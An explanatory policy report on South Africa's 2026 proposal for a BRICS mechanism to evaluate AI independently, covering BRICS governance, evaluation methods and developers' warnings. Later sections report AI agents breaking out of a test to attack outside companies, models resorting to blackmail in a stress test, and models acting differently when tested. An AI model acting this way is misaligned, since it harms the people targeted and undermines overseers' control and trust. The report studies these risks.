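# South Africa's September 2026 proposal for a BRICS mechanism to evaluate AI independently

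## What BRICS is and what evaluating AI means

BRICS is a group of eleven emerging economies named after its first five members: Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. On 13 September 2026, at the group's 18th summit in New Delhi, South African President Cyril Ramaphosa proposed that BRICS set up an international mechanism to evaluate artificial intelligence (AI) independently and scientifically. He cited warnings from the companies that build the most powerful systems, and also called for investment in developing countries' own AI capacity. What the proposal can achieve depends partly on how BRICS operates, since the group is looser than its summits suggest. It also depends on what "evaluation" means, because the word covers several jobs that require different staff and legal powers.

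### Members, partners and the chair

Brazil, Russia, India and China started BRICS in 2006, according to *Greater BRICS AI Cooperation from a Global South Perspective* (Jiang, 2026). South Africa joined in 2011, and the other six members joined in 2024 and 2025. All eleven governments have published some kind of national AI strategy or policy, the earliest seven years before the latest.

| Member | Joined | First national AI strategy or policy |
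|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 2006 (founder) | 2021 |
| Russia | 2006 (founder) | 2019 |
| India | 2006 (founder) | 2018 |
| China | 2006 (founder) | 2017 |
| South Africa | 2011 | 2024 |
| Egypt | 2024 | 2021 |
| Ethiopia | 2024 | 2024 |
| Iran | 2024 | 2024 |
| Saudi Arabia | 2024 | 2020 |
| United Arab Emirates | 2024 | 2017 |
| Indonesia | 2025 | 2020 |

About 3.8 billion people live in these countries, nearly half the world's population. Jiang puts their combined output at $29.2 trillion and calls that about a third of the global total, but it is 28% of the $105.4 trillion world total given in the same study. *The Delhi Meeting*, from India's World, gives a share of around 40% because it uses purchasing power parity, which corrects for lower prices in poorer countries.

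Published lists of BRICS members differ on Saudi Arabia. The South African Presidency's *President Ramaphosa to participate in 18th BRICS Summit in India* lists it as a full member, as does Jiang. In May, *Chair’s Statement and Outcome Document at BRICS Foreign Ministers’ Meeting* (Backer, 2026) quoted an Al Jazeera list that omits it.

BRICS leaders created a lesser status, partner country, at their summit in Kazan, Russia. They welcomed ten partners in the *Rio de Janeiro Declaration* (2025): Belarus, Bolivia, Cuba, Kazakhstan, Malaysia, Nigeria, Thailand, Uganda, Uzbekistan and Vietnam. Partners attend various ministerial and technical meetings and can endorse statements. Malaysia, Bolivia and Cuba endorsed the leaders' 2025 statement on AI, as Maiva D'Auria reported for the website of Brazil's chairship.

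Each calendar year, one member chairs BRICS, hosts the summit and picks the theme. Brazil was chair in 2025. India took over on 1 January 2026, for the fourth time according to MY Bharat's *About Meeting* (2026), and China will host the 2027 summit, as The New Indian Express reported in *BRICS chairship passes to China as PM Modi calls for 'concrete results'* (2026). In the New Delhi Declaration, BRICS (2026) counted more than four hundred meetings in thirty Indian cities during the year under India's chairship.

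Expansion has also reopened the question of the order in which members chair BRICS. In May 2026 the foreign ministers wanted proposals on the rotation ready for the leaders by September. Ramaphosa raised his idea near the end of India's year as chair, so most of the follow-up would fall to China, the next chair.

### How BRICS decides

BRICS works by consensus. Its leaders end each summit by jointly issuing a formal declaration on that basis, according to the BRICS Think Tanks Council's *Summit Declarations*. In practice, any member can veto a joint declaration, as The Hitavada's *BRICS adopts New Delhi Declaration with consensus* (2026) explains.

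BRICS has no founding treaty and no permanent secretariat. Its working rules are in documents that members have approved over time, such as its Terms of Reference and the criteria for admitting new members. At Rio the leaders noted that the Terms of Reference were still being updated, and recognised the need for a common database where members could find the group's documents. Ten months later, in the text that Backer reposted, the foreign ministers were still looking forward to putting an online archive into operation.

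BRICS also cannot compel a member to do anything. A leaders' declaration is a political promise, and each government decides whether to carry it out through its own laws and budget. India's World contrasts BRICS with NATO, the European Union and the G7 in this respect and finds that BRICS has no formal mechanism for settling disputes or managing crises.

When members have wanted firmer obligations, they have signed separate agreements. The New Development Bank, a lender founded by the five older members, has its own board of governors and membership, and some BRICS countries are still applying to join. The Contingent Reserve Arrangement, a pool of currency reserves for members in financial trouble, rests on a treaty. In May 2026 the foreign ministers welcomed agreement among technical experts on a proposed revision. An AI evaluator with the right to demand documents from companies would need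 a similar agreement, or matching laws in each member state. A network of scientists who share results would need much less, and BRICS already has research networks like this in fields such as tuberculosis.

Consensus has become harder to reach as the group has grown. The foreign ministers met in New Delhi on 14 and 15 May 2026, during the US-Israeli war on Iran. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, pressed the others to condemn the strikes and accused the United Arab Emirates, a fellow member, of direct involvement. The Emirati representative rejected the charge and accused Iran in turn. The ministers could not agree on a joint statement, so India issued a "chair's statement" in its own name (Husain, 2026, *BRICS Meeting Ends Without Joint Statement Due To West Asia Differences*).

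Two of that text's 63 paragraphs, on the Palestinian territories and on shipping in the Red Sea, have a footnote recording a member's reservations. The paragraphs on AI have none, but they still lost the standing of a joint statement because of a dispute unrelated to AI. Any BRICS plan for evaluating AI runs the same risk if it is part of a general declaration. At the September summit, however, the leaders reached agreement after back-channel talks between the Iranian and Emirati sides. They adopted their declaration on 12 September, the day before Ramaphosa made his proposal.

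### What BRICS had agreed about AI

The main text is the Leaders' Statement on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence, which BRICS leaders issued in Rio in July 2025. In *BRICS leaders issue landmark statement on global AI governance*, a report for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, Sun (2025) called it the first consensus document on the subject by BRICS leaders. Its guidelines cover only civilian AI. The leaders left each country to apply them through domestic law or any international frameworks it belongs to.

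The statement devotes far more space to development than to danger. The leaders affirmed every country's right to develop and use AI and to write its own rules for it. They wanted fewer barriers to the technology, its "critical components" and research funding. They encouraged open-source models and warned against technical standards that keep smaller companies and developing economies out of the market. The statement also covers jobs, energy use, copyright and faked images. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, said in his opening speech that AI must not become "a privilege for a handful of countries" (quoted in D'Auria, *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few*).

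The leaders placed the United Nations (UN) at the centre of global AI governance and wrote that fragmentation and duplication of effort "must be avoided at all costs". They promised to help bring two UN projects into operation, a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an international scientific panel on AI. A new BRICS mechanism fits uneasily with these commitments, but they don't rule it out. The leaders also recognised "complementary roles" for regional frameworks and said they would remain open to revisiting the guidelines. Supporters of Ramaphosa's proposal would have to show that the mechanism does something the UN bodies do not.

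The leaders wrote in less depth about safety. They acknowledged immediate and long-term risks, to be handled "in accordance with national policies and security considerations", and singled out fraud, cybercrime and other malicious uses. They asked for independent audits, but only to catch bias and discrimination. In a short passage on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term that usually means AI able to match people across most intellectual work, they called for ethical research and responsible deployment. They warned of economic harm if a few actors controlled AGI, since inequality could grow and poorer countries could become dependent in new ways. They did not mention the possibility that such a system might escape its makers' control.

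The BRICS foreign ministers met in New York on 26 September 2025, with India in the chair, and reaffirmed their commitment to carrying out the Rio statement (BRICS, 2025). According to *BRICS calls for inclusive global AI governance* (2025), a report from the South African government news service SAnews, they called for AI governance under the UN and looked forward to BRICS helping developing countries build AI skills and capacity.

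In May 2026 they repeated their commitment to the Rio statement and praised two conferences outside the group's own structures, India's AI Impact Summit and the World AI Conference in Shanghai. They spoke of keeping AI safe, secure and reliable, and of "mitigating potential risks", but did not say who should check whether a given system is safe, which is the gap Ramaphosa's proposal addresses. Neither the Rio statement nor the May text gives BRICS itself a role in examining AI models.

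### Frontier AI and three ways to evaluate it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write code, answer medical questions and draft a contract, unlike software built for one job, such as reading chest X-rays. Tests that were hard for the best models become easy for their successors, so evaluators have to keep writing new tests.

The companies that train such models ("developers") include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and China's DeepSeek. Jiang lists frontier algorithms and advanced chips among the areas where BRICS countries still face serious constraints. Most members would therefore be evaluating systems that others built.

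Suppose a developer says its model cannot break into a power company's computer network without expert help. Outsiders could respond by testing the model, auditing the developer's evidence or summarising published research.

**Testing** means running the model. The testers build a mock network, give the model the tools a hacker would have, and count how often it breaks in. They need computing power, people who know how to attack networks, and access to the model. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so testers can start without asking the developer. For other models they depend on the developer, who may offer only the public version with its safeguards on. A break-in is strong evidence against the claim, but a failure to break in is weaker evidence for it, because better tools or more attempts might have worked and a model may behave differently when it detects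 that it is being tested.

**Auditing** means examining the developer's own case. The developer has presumably run tests before making its announcement. Auditors ask for the logs, check how many attempts the model got and whether anyone left out awkward results, and judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion. They can also look into matters that prompting can't reveal, such as how well the company protects the model from theft or who responds when its monitoring raises an alarm. But they see only what the developer chooses to show them unless a law or contract obliges it to show more, so BRICS's lack of binding powers would hinder auditing more than other kinds of evaluation.

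**Summarising** means that a group of experts collects the published studies on AI and hacking, compares their methods, and sets out where the findings agree and conflict. The experts need no access to the model. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does this for climate research, and the UN scientific panel that BRICS leaders backed at Rio has a similar task for AI. Summaries are cheap by comparison and don't put trade secrets at risk, so governments can agree to them fairly easily. They are also slow. A model released last month has little published research behind it, so the experts could say what is known about AI and hacking in general but not whether this developer's claim is true.

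Specialists normally use "evaluation" for testing and auditing, and "scientific assessment" for expert summaries of research. "Independent scientific evaluation" could cover both, and what BRICS would have to build depends on which is meant. A panel that summarises research could start with a list of members and a modest budget, while a testing centre would need laboratories, staff and agreements with AI developers, most of which are outside BRICS.

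An evaluator is independent if the developer or government whose system or claims it judges does not control, fund or choose it. Scientists appointed and funded by BRICS governments could meet that standard when they evaluate an American company's model. It would be much harder for them to meet it when evaluating a DeepSeek model if the Chinese government could veto their budget or report.

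## What Ramaphosa proposed in New Delhi

Ramaphosa made his proposal on Sunday, 13 September 2026, in a session on inclusive growth that both member and partner countries attended. *Statement by His Excellency President Cyril Ramaphosa*, which his office published the same day, contains thirteen sentences on AI, between a passage on minerals and one on telescopes and vaccines. One sentence proposes the mechanism and another lists what should back it, so the interpretation of the proposal depends heavily on individual words.

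### The argument

Ramaphosa began with the benefits of AI, saying it could bring "a new era of productivity and human progress" and, if used well, help to reduce inequality, poverty and underdevelopment. He named medicine, education, scientific discovery and agriculture among the fields it could transform. These themes were familiar to BRICS, whose 2025 statement on AI is mostly about development.

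Ramaphosa argued that leaders "must listen carefully" to the people building the most powerful systems, because those people are themselves warning of danger. The dangers he listed were advanced cyber operations, help with making biological weapons, autonomous action, manipulation, mass surveillance, disruption of employment and systems that people may find difficult to control.

These dangers require different kinds of evidence. A testing team can measure whether a model helps with a cyberattack or gives useful answers to someone trying to make a pathogen. It can also study, with more difficulty, whether a model acts on its own initiative or resists correction. Job losses and mass surveillance depend largely on what employers and governments do with AI, so laboratory tests of a model would reveal little about either. A body covering all of these dangers would need economists and human rights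 researchers as well as engineers.

Developers' warnings about their own products deserve attention because companies normally have a commercial reason to play down the dangers. But developers can also have reasons to exaggerate. Warning that a system is powerful also advertises it, and expensive safety rules may hurt small competitors more than large ones. Independent evaluation would help in either case, because the evaluators would not have to take a company's word for the danger or the safeguards. Ramaphosa did not make this point, though it is probably the best reason for moving from the warnings to his proposal.

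His own next step was more general. He said leaders should "neither fear AI nor approach it recklessly" and should ensure that human governance advances as fast as AI does. He did not ask companies to slow down, although several AI executives were calling for a slowdown at the time. Tamsin Metelerkamp's Daily Maverick report, republished as allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026), covered the speech alongside those calls.

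Ramaphosa did not mention Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, until this point. He named Amodei as one of the people in the industry who want AI companies to face "formal external checks, audits and government authority", and said that South Africa agreed. He added that such oversight is standard practice in aviation, pharmaceuticals, nuclear power and finance.

The comparison is fair, but it supports a stronger mechanism than the one he went on to propose. Regulators certify an aircraft design before airlines carry passengers in it. A company generally cannot sell a new drug until a regulator has approved it, and nuclear plants and banks need licences. In all four industries, an authority has the legal power to refuse permission, usually under national law. The international bodies in these fields usually do less. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits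 how well governments supervise aviation but does not certify aircraft. An AI evaluator of the kind Ramaphosa described could supply findings to regulators, but it could not keep a model off the market by itself.

Drug regulation also suggests how such an evaluator might work. The manufacturer normally pays for the trials and the regulator examines the data, so the regulator's role is closer to auditing than to testing.

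Ramaphosa concluded that technology must never outrun "our capacity to understand it, supervise it and control it". Evaluation helps with understanding, but supervision and control require legal powers, which may be why he did not propose evaluation alone.

### The wording of the proposal

South Africa wants BRICS to set up what Ramaphosa called "an international mechanism for the independent scientific evaluation of AI". The proposal comes from one member and does not commit the group to anything. If the leaders adopted it as worded, BRICS would have to create the mechanism rather than just praise work under way elsewhere.

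"Mechanism" could mean a permanent agency with its own laboratories, a panel that meets twice a year or an agreement among existing institutes to share results. "International" could include countries outside BRICS, and later in the speech Ramaphosa called for deeper cooperation with partner countries in science and technology.

Ramaphosa did not say whom the mechanism should be independent of. His proposal follows a passage on outside checks for companies, so he probably meant independent of developers. BRICS would have to decide whether it should also be independent of governments.

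The kind of evaluation is also unclear. The mention of audits a few sentences earlier suggests examining companies, but "scientific" could equally describe a panel of academics. Ramaphosa didn't qualify "AI" either, so read literally it includes software that scores loan applications or recognises faces, although the warnings he cited concern frontier AI. A mechanism with a small budget would have to choose what to evaluate.

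### The four supports

Ramaphosa wanted the mechanism backed by "meaningful human-control principles", mandatory reporting of serious incidents, safeguards that become stronger as capability increases, and investment in sovereign AI capacity. He did not say whether the mechanism would run these measures or governments would adopt them separately.

BRICS could agree on human-control principles most easily, since leaders can adopt principles in a declaration without changing any law. Diplomats and campaigners have long used the phrase "meaningful human control" in talks about autonomous weapons, where they argue over how much a person must know and decide before a weapon fires. Civilian AI raises similar questions. If an AI agent asks an employee to approve two hundred actions an hour, the employee is formally in charge but may not be checking any of them. Principles would have to specify which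 actions need approval, who can stop a system, and how much time and information that person must have. Ramaphosa did not address these details or say whether the principles would apply to military AI, which BRICS leaders left out of their 2025 guidelines.

Mandatory incident reporting would require far more of BRICS, because each government would have to pass its own law or join a treaty to create a legal duty backed by a penalty. Lawmakers would also need to define a serious incident. If the definition covered only deaths and major damage, a company could stay silent about a model that broke out of a test environment without hurting anyone, but if it covered every malfunction, officials would receive more reports than they could handle.

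They would also have to decide who reports. A hospital may notice a failure before the developer does, but the developer may be the only one who knows that the same fault exists in thousands of other places. A developer with no office in a BRICS country would be hard to punish for not reporting. Governments might also keep the reports to themselves. In their 2025 statement, the BRICS leaders wrote that global AI governance must "respect sovereignty", and a member could cite those words to withhold reports about systems its own agencies use. An evaluator would learn much less if it saw only the incidents that governments were willing to share.

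The call for "progressively stronger safeguards as capability increases" is the most closely connected to evaluation, because it depends on measuring capability. Suppose evaluators agree on a test of whether a model can guide a beginner through an attack on a water utility. If a model passed, its developer would have to add protections before releasing it, such as checks on who uses it and better security against theft, and the evaluators would test those protections too. Developers could release models that failed the test under ordinary rules.

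Ramaphosa did not say who would set such thresholds, or what should happen when a model crosses one before the safeguards are ready. The second omission matters more for open-weight models, because once people have downloaded a model's parameters, the developer cannot recall them or force users to keep new safeguards on. These models therefore have to be evaluated before release. BRICS leaders encouraged open-source AI in 2025, and a rule that delayed the release of powerful open models would be hard to reconcile with that position.

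The last support is "simultaneous investment in sovereign AI capacity for developing economy countries". Sovereign AI capacity means a country's own computing power, data, skills and models. "Simultaneous" implies that poorer countries should not have to accept safety rules now in return for a promise of investment later. That could make the package easier for BRICS to accept, since its leaders had already warned that technical standards might shut developing economies out of the market.

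Investment could also help the evaluators directly, because a country without computing power or trained staff cannot test advanced models. But testing models and building them require the same scarce chips and engineers, and a government under pressure to create jobs may well put building first. The more models BRICS governments own or finance, the more often the mechanism would also have to judge its own funders' projects.

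### What he left open

Ramaphosa did not name the mechanism's members, host country or lead ministry, give a date, or say how its scientists would be chosen. Governments could appoint them directly, which would be quick, or scientific academies could nominate them, which would offer somewhat more protection from political pressure.

He did not say how much it would cost either. Elsewhere in the speech he supported "a balanced and gradual expansion" of the New Development Bank and welcomed talks on a New Investment Platform and a BRICS guarantee scheme. Any of these might help to pay for data centres, but he did not connect them with AI. They are also a poor fit for an evaluator, which needs money every year for salaries and computing time and earns no revenue to repay a loan.

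He said nothing about access to models. Evaluators could begin with open-weight models, but to examine American companies' closed models in any depth, they would need the companies' cooperation. Without it, they would need a law that made access a condition of doing business in the large BRICS markets. Such a law might work if India, Brazil and China all passed one, but South Africa could achieve little by passing one alone.

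The mechanism's powers are just as unclear. Ramaphosa used the phrase "government authority" in the sentence about Amodei to describe what some people in the industry want, but did not repeat it in the proposal. Under the published wording, the mechanism could evaluate a model but could not order a developer to change or withdraw it.

Ramaphosa also did not explain how the mechanism would relate to the UN's work on AI. His only reference to the UN in this speech was to a forty-year-old resolution on the right to development. In a closed session of the summit the day before, he said that South Africa wants a global system "with the UN Charter at its centre" and that BRICS should show that multilateral cooperation "delivers practical results", according to SAnews' *President calls on BRICS to strengthen multilateral order* (2026). The two speeches suggest that he saw the mechanism as an addition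 to the UN's work and not a rival to it, but this is an inference. Other members could fairly ask for a clearer answer, because they promised in 2025 to support the UN's AI panel and to avoid duplication.

### AI in the New Delhi Declaration

The leaders adopted the summit's declaration the day before Ramaphosa spoke (Business Standard, *Brics adopts Delhi Declaration by consensus*, 2026), so it could not have been a response to his speech, and omitting the mechanism would not amount to rejecting it. Officials negotiate these texts well before the leaders arrive, so South Africa may have raised the idea with other governments then, or it may have kept it for the speech.

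The AI passage appears in 中国网's *金砖国家领导人第十八次会晤新德里宣言（摘要）* (2026), an abridged Chinese text of the declaration from the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily. The leaders recognised that AI offers huge opportunities for economic growth and sustainable development. They called its use for growth and social welfare essential to a just, equal and prosperous future for all countries, especially those of the Global South. They also praised the World AI Conference in Shanghai and the accompanying high-level meeting on AI governance for strengthening international cooperation.

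In a separate passage on industry, they welcomed the opening of a BRICS centre, set up with the UN Industrial Development Organization, that runs exchanges on using AI and other new technologies in manufacturing. The abridged text contains nothing on AI's dangers, evaluation or incident reports.

The newspaper's cuts may explain some of this. In May the BRICS foreign ministers praised both India's AI Impact Summit and the Shanghai conference, but the People's Daily version mentions only the Shanghai event. Still, the full declaration probably does emphasize opportunity. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, wrote an English summary, which Guangming Online ran as Zhang (2026), *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi*. Its one sentence on AI is about "immense opportunities" for growth and development.

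The declaration did mention another South African proposal for an expert body. In the fuller Chinese text that Xinhua released, available as 深圳新闻网's *金砖国家领导人第十八次会晤新德里宣言（全文）* (2026), the leaders took note of a proposal by South Africa and Brazil for an international panel on inequality. Taking note is about the weakest response leaders can give, because it neither endorses a proposal nor offers money, but it puts the idea on record, and supporters can build on that at the next summit. The inequality panel also had Brazil's backing, whereas Ramaphosa presented the AI mechanism as South Africa's proposal alone.

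The Pioneer's *BRICS adopts New Delhi Declaration as Modi seeks stronger Global South role* (2026) reported that on the opening day India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for equal participation in writing international rules for AI and other critical technologies. He also proposed a ten-point BRICS plan for reforming global governance, to be ready before the next summit, and a digital register showing which authority is responsible for each BRICS decision, the deadline and the progress made. The register would do little for Ramaphosa's proposal, which is not yet a BRICS decision. The proposal is more likely to be taken up through the ten-point plan, since Modi wanted the plan to deal with rule-making.

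### Press coverage and follow-up

Several outlets made the proposal sound larger, narrower or more finished than it was. SAnews, the government's news agency, announced a call for "global oversight" in *SA calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026) and changed Ramaphosa's "government authority" to "government oversight". The change is small, and Ramaphosa used "oversight" in his next sentence, but an authority can give orders while an overseer may only watch. *South Africa's president calls for independent AI oversight mechanism under BRICS* (2026), a report by Turkey's Anadolu Agency that ran in The Express Tribune, also described an "oversight mechanism", although Ramaphosa had asked for a mechanism to evaluate AI.

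The word "panel" comes from the trade press. *Ramaphosa warns against 'reckless' AI approach* (Mzekandaba, 2026) quotes the proposal correctly, but its summary describes an "independent international panel", which suggests a committee of experts when the speech allows other designs. The article also links the proposal to AI models that escape test environments to hack companies or blackmail people. Those incidents are useful background, but Ramaphosa did not mention any.

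Xinhua's *South Africa calls for inclusive BRICS AI framework* (2026), which draws on a South African Broadcasting Corporation report, gives a milder version of the proposal, presenting it as part of a call for a "co-operative, safe and inclusive framework". It quotes the mechanism and all four supports but doesn't explain why Ramaphosa wanted them, leaving out the developers' warnings, the comparison with other industries and the mention of Amodei.

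Whitehead (2026), in *Ramaphosa Proposes BRICS Mechanism for Independent Scientific Evaluation of AI*, named Amodei in the headline as the person Ramaphosa was citing. That is accurate if it refers to outside checks on companies. But Ramaphosa did not credit Amodei with the idea of a BRICS mechanism, and he attributed the list of dangers to developers in general.

The headline of Patel (2026) in The Citizen, a South African newspaper, was *Ramaphosa Backs China's Brics AI plan, warns against risks*, but the published text of Ramaphosa's speech does not mention China or any Chinese plan. President Xi Jinping did call for faster work on global AI governance that day, according to RIA Novosti's *Си Цзиньпин призвал ускорить создание глобальной системы управления ИИ* (2026). Another newspaper reported that Ramaphosa warned AI could "wipe out jobs", but he said "disruption of employment", which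 can also mean that people change jobs or do the same job differently.

Attention soon shifted away from the proposal. Ramaphosa devoted his weekly newsletter on Monday, 14 September, to the summit, but its main message was that South Africa should use BRICS to expand trade and investment, SAnews reported in *South Africa Must Use BRICS Membership to Improve Lives* (allAfrica, 2026). The latest news report found on the proposal is Whitehead's, from 15 September. No public reply from BRICS or another member government has been found, nor has a South African paper setting out the details. The lack of a visible response is only weak evidence that nothing has happened, because news reports could easily have missed a line in the minutes of an autumn working group.

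## The developers' warnings behind the proposal

Ramaphosa spoke at the end of a week of unusually blunt warnings from developers about their own systems. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). A few days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the whole industry to slow down. Ramaphosa mentioned him by name in New Delhi the next day.

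### Amodei's call and the July letter

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can catch up, though he did not ask anyone to stop training. This was a change from January, when he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI was "fundamentally untenable".

Amodei gave two reasons. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because companies were using AI to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident in July, when OpenAI agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The damage was small, but he thought that more capable agents with the same faults could cause a catastrophe.

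His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Amodei suggested METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, and compared the arrangement to bank supervisors who work inside banks. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
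2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Governments help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible and verifiable.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed within hours. Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*, quotes him promising independent evaluators the same access at OpenAI, which outsiders can check. Elon Musk of xAI wrote only "Dario is right", which committed xAI to nothing. Google DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis also backed the direction, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026) in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*.

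Ramaphosa credited Amodei with wanting outside checks, audits and government authority over AI companies. That is a fair summary of the first step in Amodei's plan, because he also called on governments to make other frontier companies match Anthropic's commitment. South Africa can therefore cite Amodei in favour of audits, but the rest of his plan suits BRICS much less and does not support making it the auditor. Amodei wanted democracies to coordinate among themselves and deal with authoritarian states separately, and Semafor reported that in January he had recommended controls on chip exports to China. BRICS leaders had asked for roughly the opposite in 2025, when they called for fewer barriers to AI's "critical components".

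An earlier open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), had wider backing inside the industry. Employees of frontier AI companies published it on 28 July, and Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed it. It had 1,171 signatures at one count and 1,224 in the version Zvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories wrote that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown.

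Zvi stresses that the signatories did not ask for the slowdown itself. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the tools as something to have ready in case a slowdown becomes necessary. The letter is good evidence that worry extends well beyond one chief executive, but not of what most AI workers think, since the signatories were volunteers.

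### The seven dangers

Four of the seven dangers on Ramaphosa's list appear in one sentence of Amodei's September essay: cyberattacks, bioterrorism, economic disruption and loss of control. Developers had also warned about the other three, though sometimes only in passing. The evidence is much better for some dangers than for others.

The evidence for these warnings is strongest for cyber operations. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of misbehaving agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That window runs from March to September 2027, so it is too early to say whether he was right. On a smaller scale, the OpenAI agents got into at least two outside companies in July, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*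 (2026). Dawn Song, a vice-president for AI research at Meta, wrote in a comment on the July letter that two tests, CyberGym and ExploitGym, show AI agents finding and exploiting real software flaws.

More evidence came on 30 November, after the speech, when Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, VandeHei and Allen reported, but cryptographers were alarmed enough to form an emergency review group. An outside team can rerun a hacking test or check a mathematical attack, so this is the easiest of the seven dangers for a new evaluator to start with.

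There is less public evidence on biological weapons than on hacking. In January Amodei warned that individuals might use AI to make them. *'Dario is right'* (Brewster, 2026) reports that, shortly before his September essay, Anthropic revealed that people had used Claude in attempts to do so. These attempts show that some people have the intent, but not that the model told anyone more than a textbook would, or that anyone could have carried out the laboratory work. Researchers can measure how much a model helps by giving beginners a related but harmless task and comparing those who have the model with those who have only a search engine. Publishing the details can be dangerous, so the public has to take more on trust than it does with hacking. The same problem would be awkward for a BRICS evaluator, because eleven governments would have to decide which of them may see the results.

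Autonomous action means that a system pursues a goal over many steps without a person directing each one. In June, according to Semafor, Anthropic announced that its models could increasingly design and develop their own successors, and that Claude was writing 80% of the company's code. Amodei recalled in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that only four years earlier AI could barely write a coherent line of code. The 80% figure does not show that Claude runs the research, since people can still choose the projects and review the results. Anthropic also has a reason to publicise the number, because it sells Claude to programmers. The July attack is more persuasive evidence of autonomous action, because the agents went after targets that nobody had asked them to attack, and OpenAI had no commercial reason to invent that.

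Developers had said less about manipulation. Amodei wrote that the models of 2023 were not capable of significant deception or manipulation, but that the picture today is "totally different". People can use AI to deceive others, as scammers did with Claude on dating apps. A model can also manipulate someone without being told to. Mzekandaba reported that some of the 16 models in Anthropic's stress test resorted to blackmail to complete a task. Researchers design such tests to provoke bad behaviour, so the result shows what models can do under pressure, not how often they do it in ordinary use. Neither example measures whether AI can change what large numbers of voters believe, which would probably worry governments most.

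The warnings about mass surveillance mainly concern governments. In January Amodei named repression by autocratic states as one way powerful AI could lead to disaster. Anthropic's September disclosures included the use of Claude to spy on Ukraine, but that is espionage against a country at war, not surveillance of a whole population. The best argument for taking the danger seriously is economic. Governments can collect far more messages and camera footage than officials have time to review, and AI makes reviewing them cheap. A BRICS body that took this warning seriously would have to examine how the members that fund it use AI.

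In May 2025 Amodei made one of the industry's most specific forecasts about employment, saying that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to between 10% and 20%. Economists have mostly been more cautious. Daron Acemoglu of MIT, long a sceptic about AI's effect on productivity, thinks that AI will probably displace 10% of jobs within the next decade, according to Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*. The two forecasts are closer than they look, because entry-level office jobs are only part of all jobs. If they made up a tenth of the total, eliminating half of them would remove 5% of all jobs. The main disagreement is over speed, which matters because a labour market can absorb job losses more easily when they are spread over a longer period.

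A 2025 study of US payroll records by Erik Brynjolfsson and two Stanford colleagues found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work since late 2022. The Budget Lab at Yale, also in 2025, found no discernible disruption to the US labour market as a whole in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The findings are compatible, because job losses among young workers in a few occupations have little effect on total employment. Both studies predate the models behind the 2026 warnings. They give some support to Amodei's claim about which workers would lose jobs first, but not to his forecast of mass unemployment.

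Loss of control is the most serious danger on the list and the hardest to test. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. This was a personal judgement, since there are no past cases from which to calculate it. He also said that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. A government can use that statement more easily, because auditors can ask a company for its plan but cannot check a probability of extinction.

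*Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes a similar admission from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep responsibly scaling at full speed for much longer. Amodei acknowledged that incidents like the July attack, but less severe, had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. These incidents show that agents can get past their developers' controls, but they still fall far short of a system that people cannot switch off, and the central disagreement is over how far. David Sacks, who advises President Donald Trump on technology, said of the fear, "I think this is becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

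### How far to trust the warnings

Developers use their models before the public does, and they see failed tests and near misses that never reach the news. When Pachocki writes that monitoring is not good enough, he is describing his own company's systems. A government that ignored him would need a better source of information, which most governments do not have.

This advantage does not apply equally to all seven dangers. An engineer at OpenAI knows more than almost anyone about whether its agents obey instructions, but has no special knowledge of how many call-centre workers in Durban will lose their jobs or what an interior ministry will do with facial recognition. Ramaphosa attributed the whole list to the builders, which gave every danger on it the same authority. That attribution adds the most credibility to the warnings about hacking, autonomy and control, and the least to those about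 employment and surveillance.

The warnings can also harm the developers who make them, which is a reason to believe them. In August, Altman said OpenAI would pause much of its model development for two weeks to strengthen its defences, Mzekandaba reported. On 14 September, Trump dismissed the reasoning behind the proposed slowdown as a "sick conspiracy", according to Grech. Curi (2026) wrote in *Washington's message to AI execs* that AI leaders were turning into a "monumental political liability" in Washington by late October. A company that wanted only favours from the US government would probably have chosen another message.

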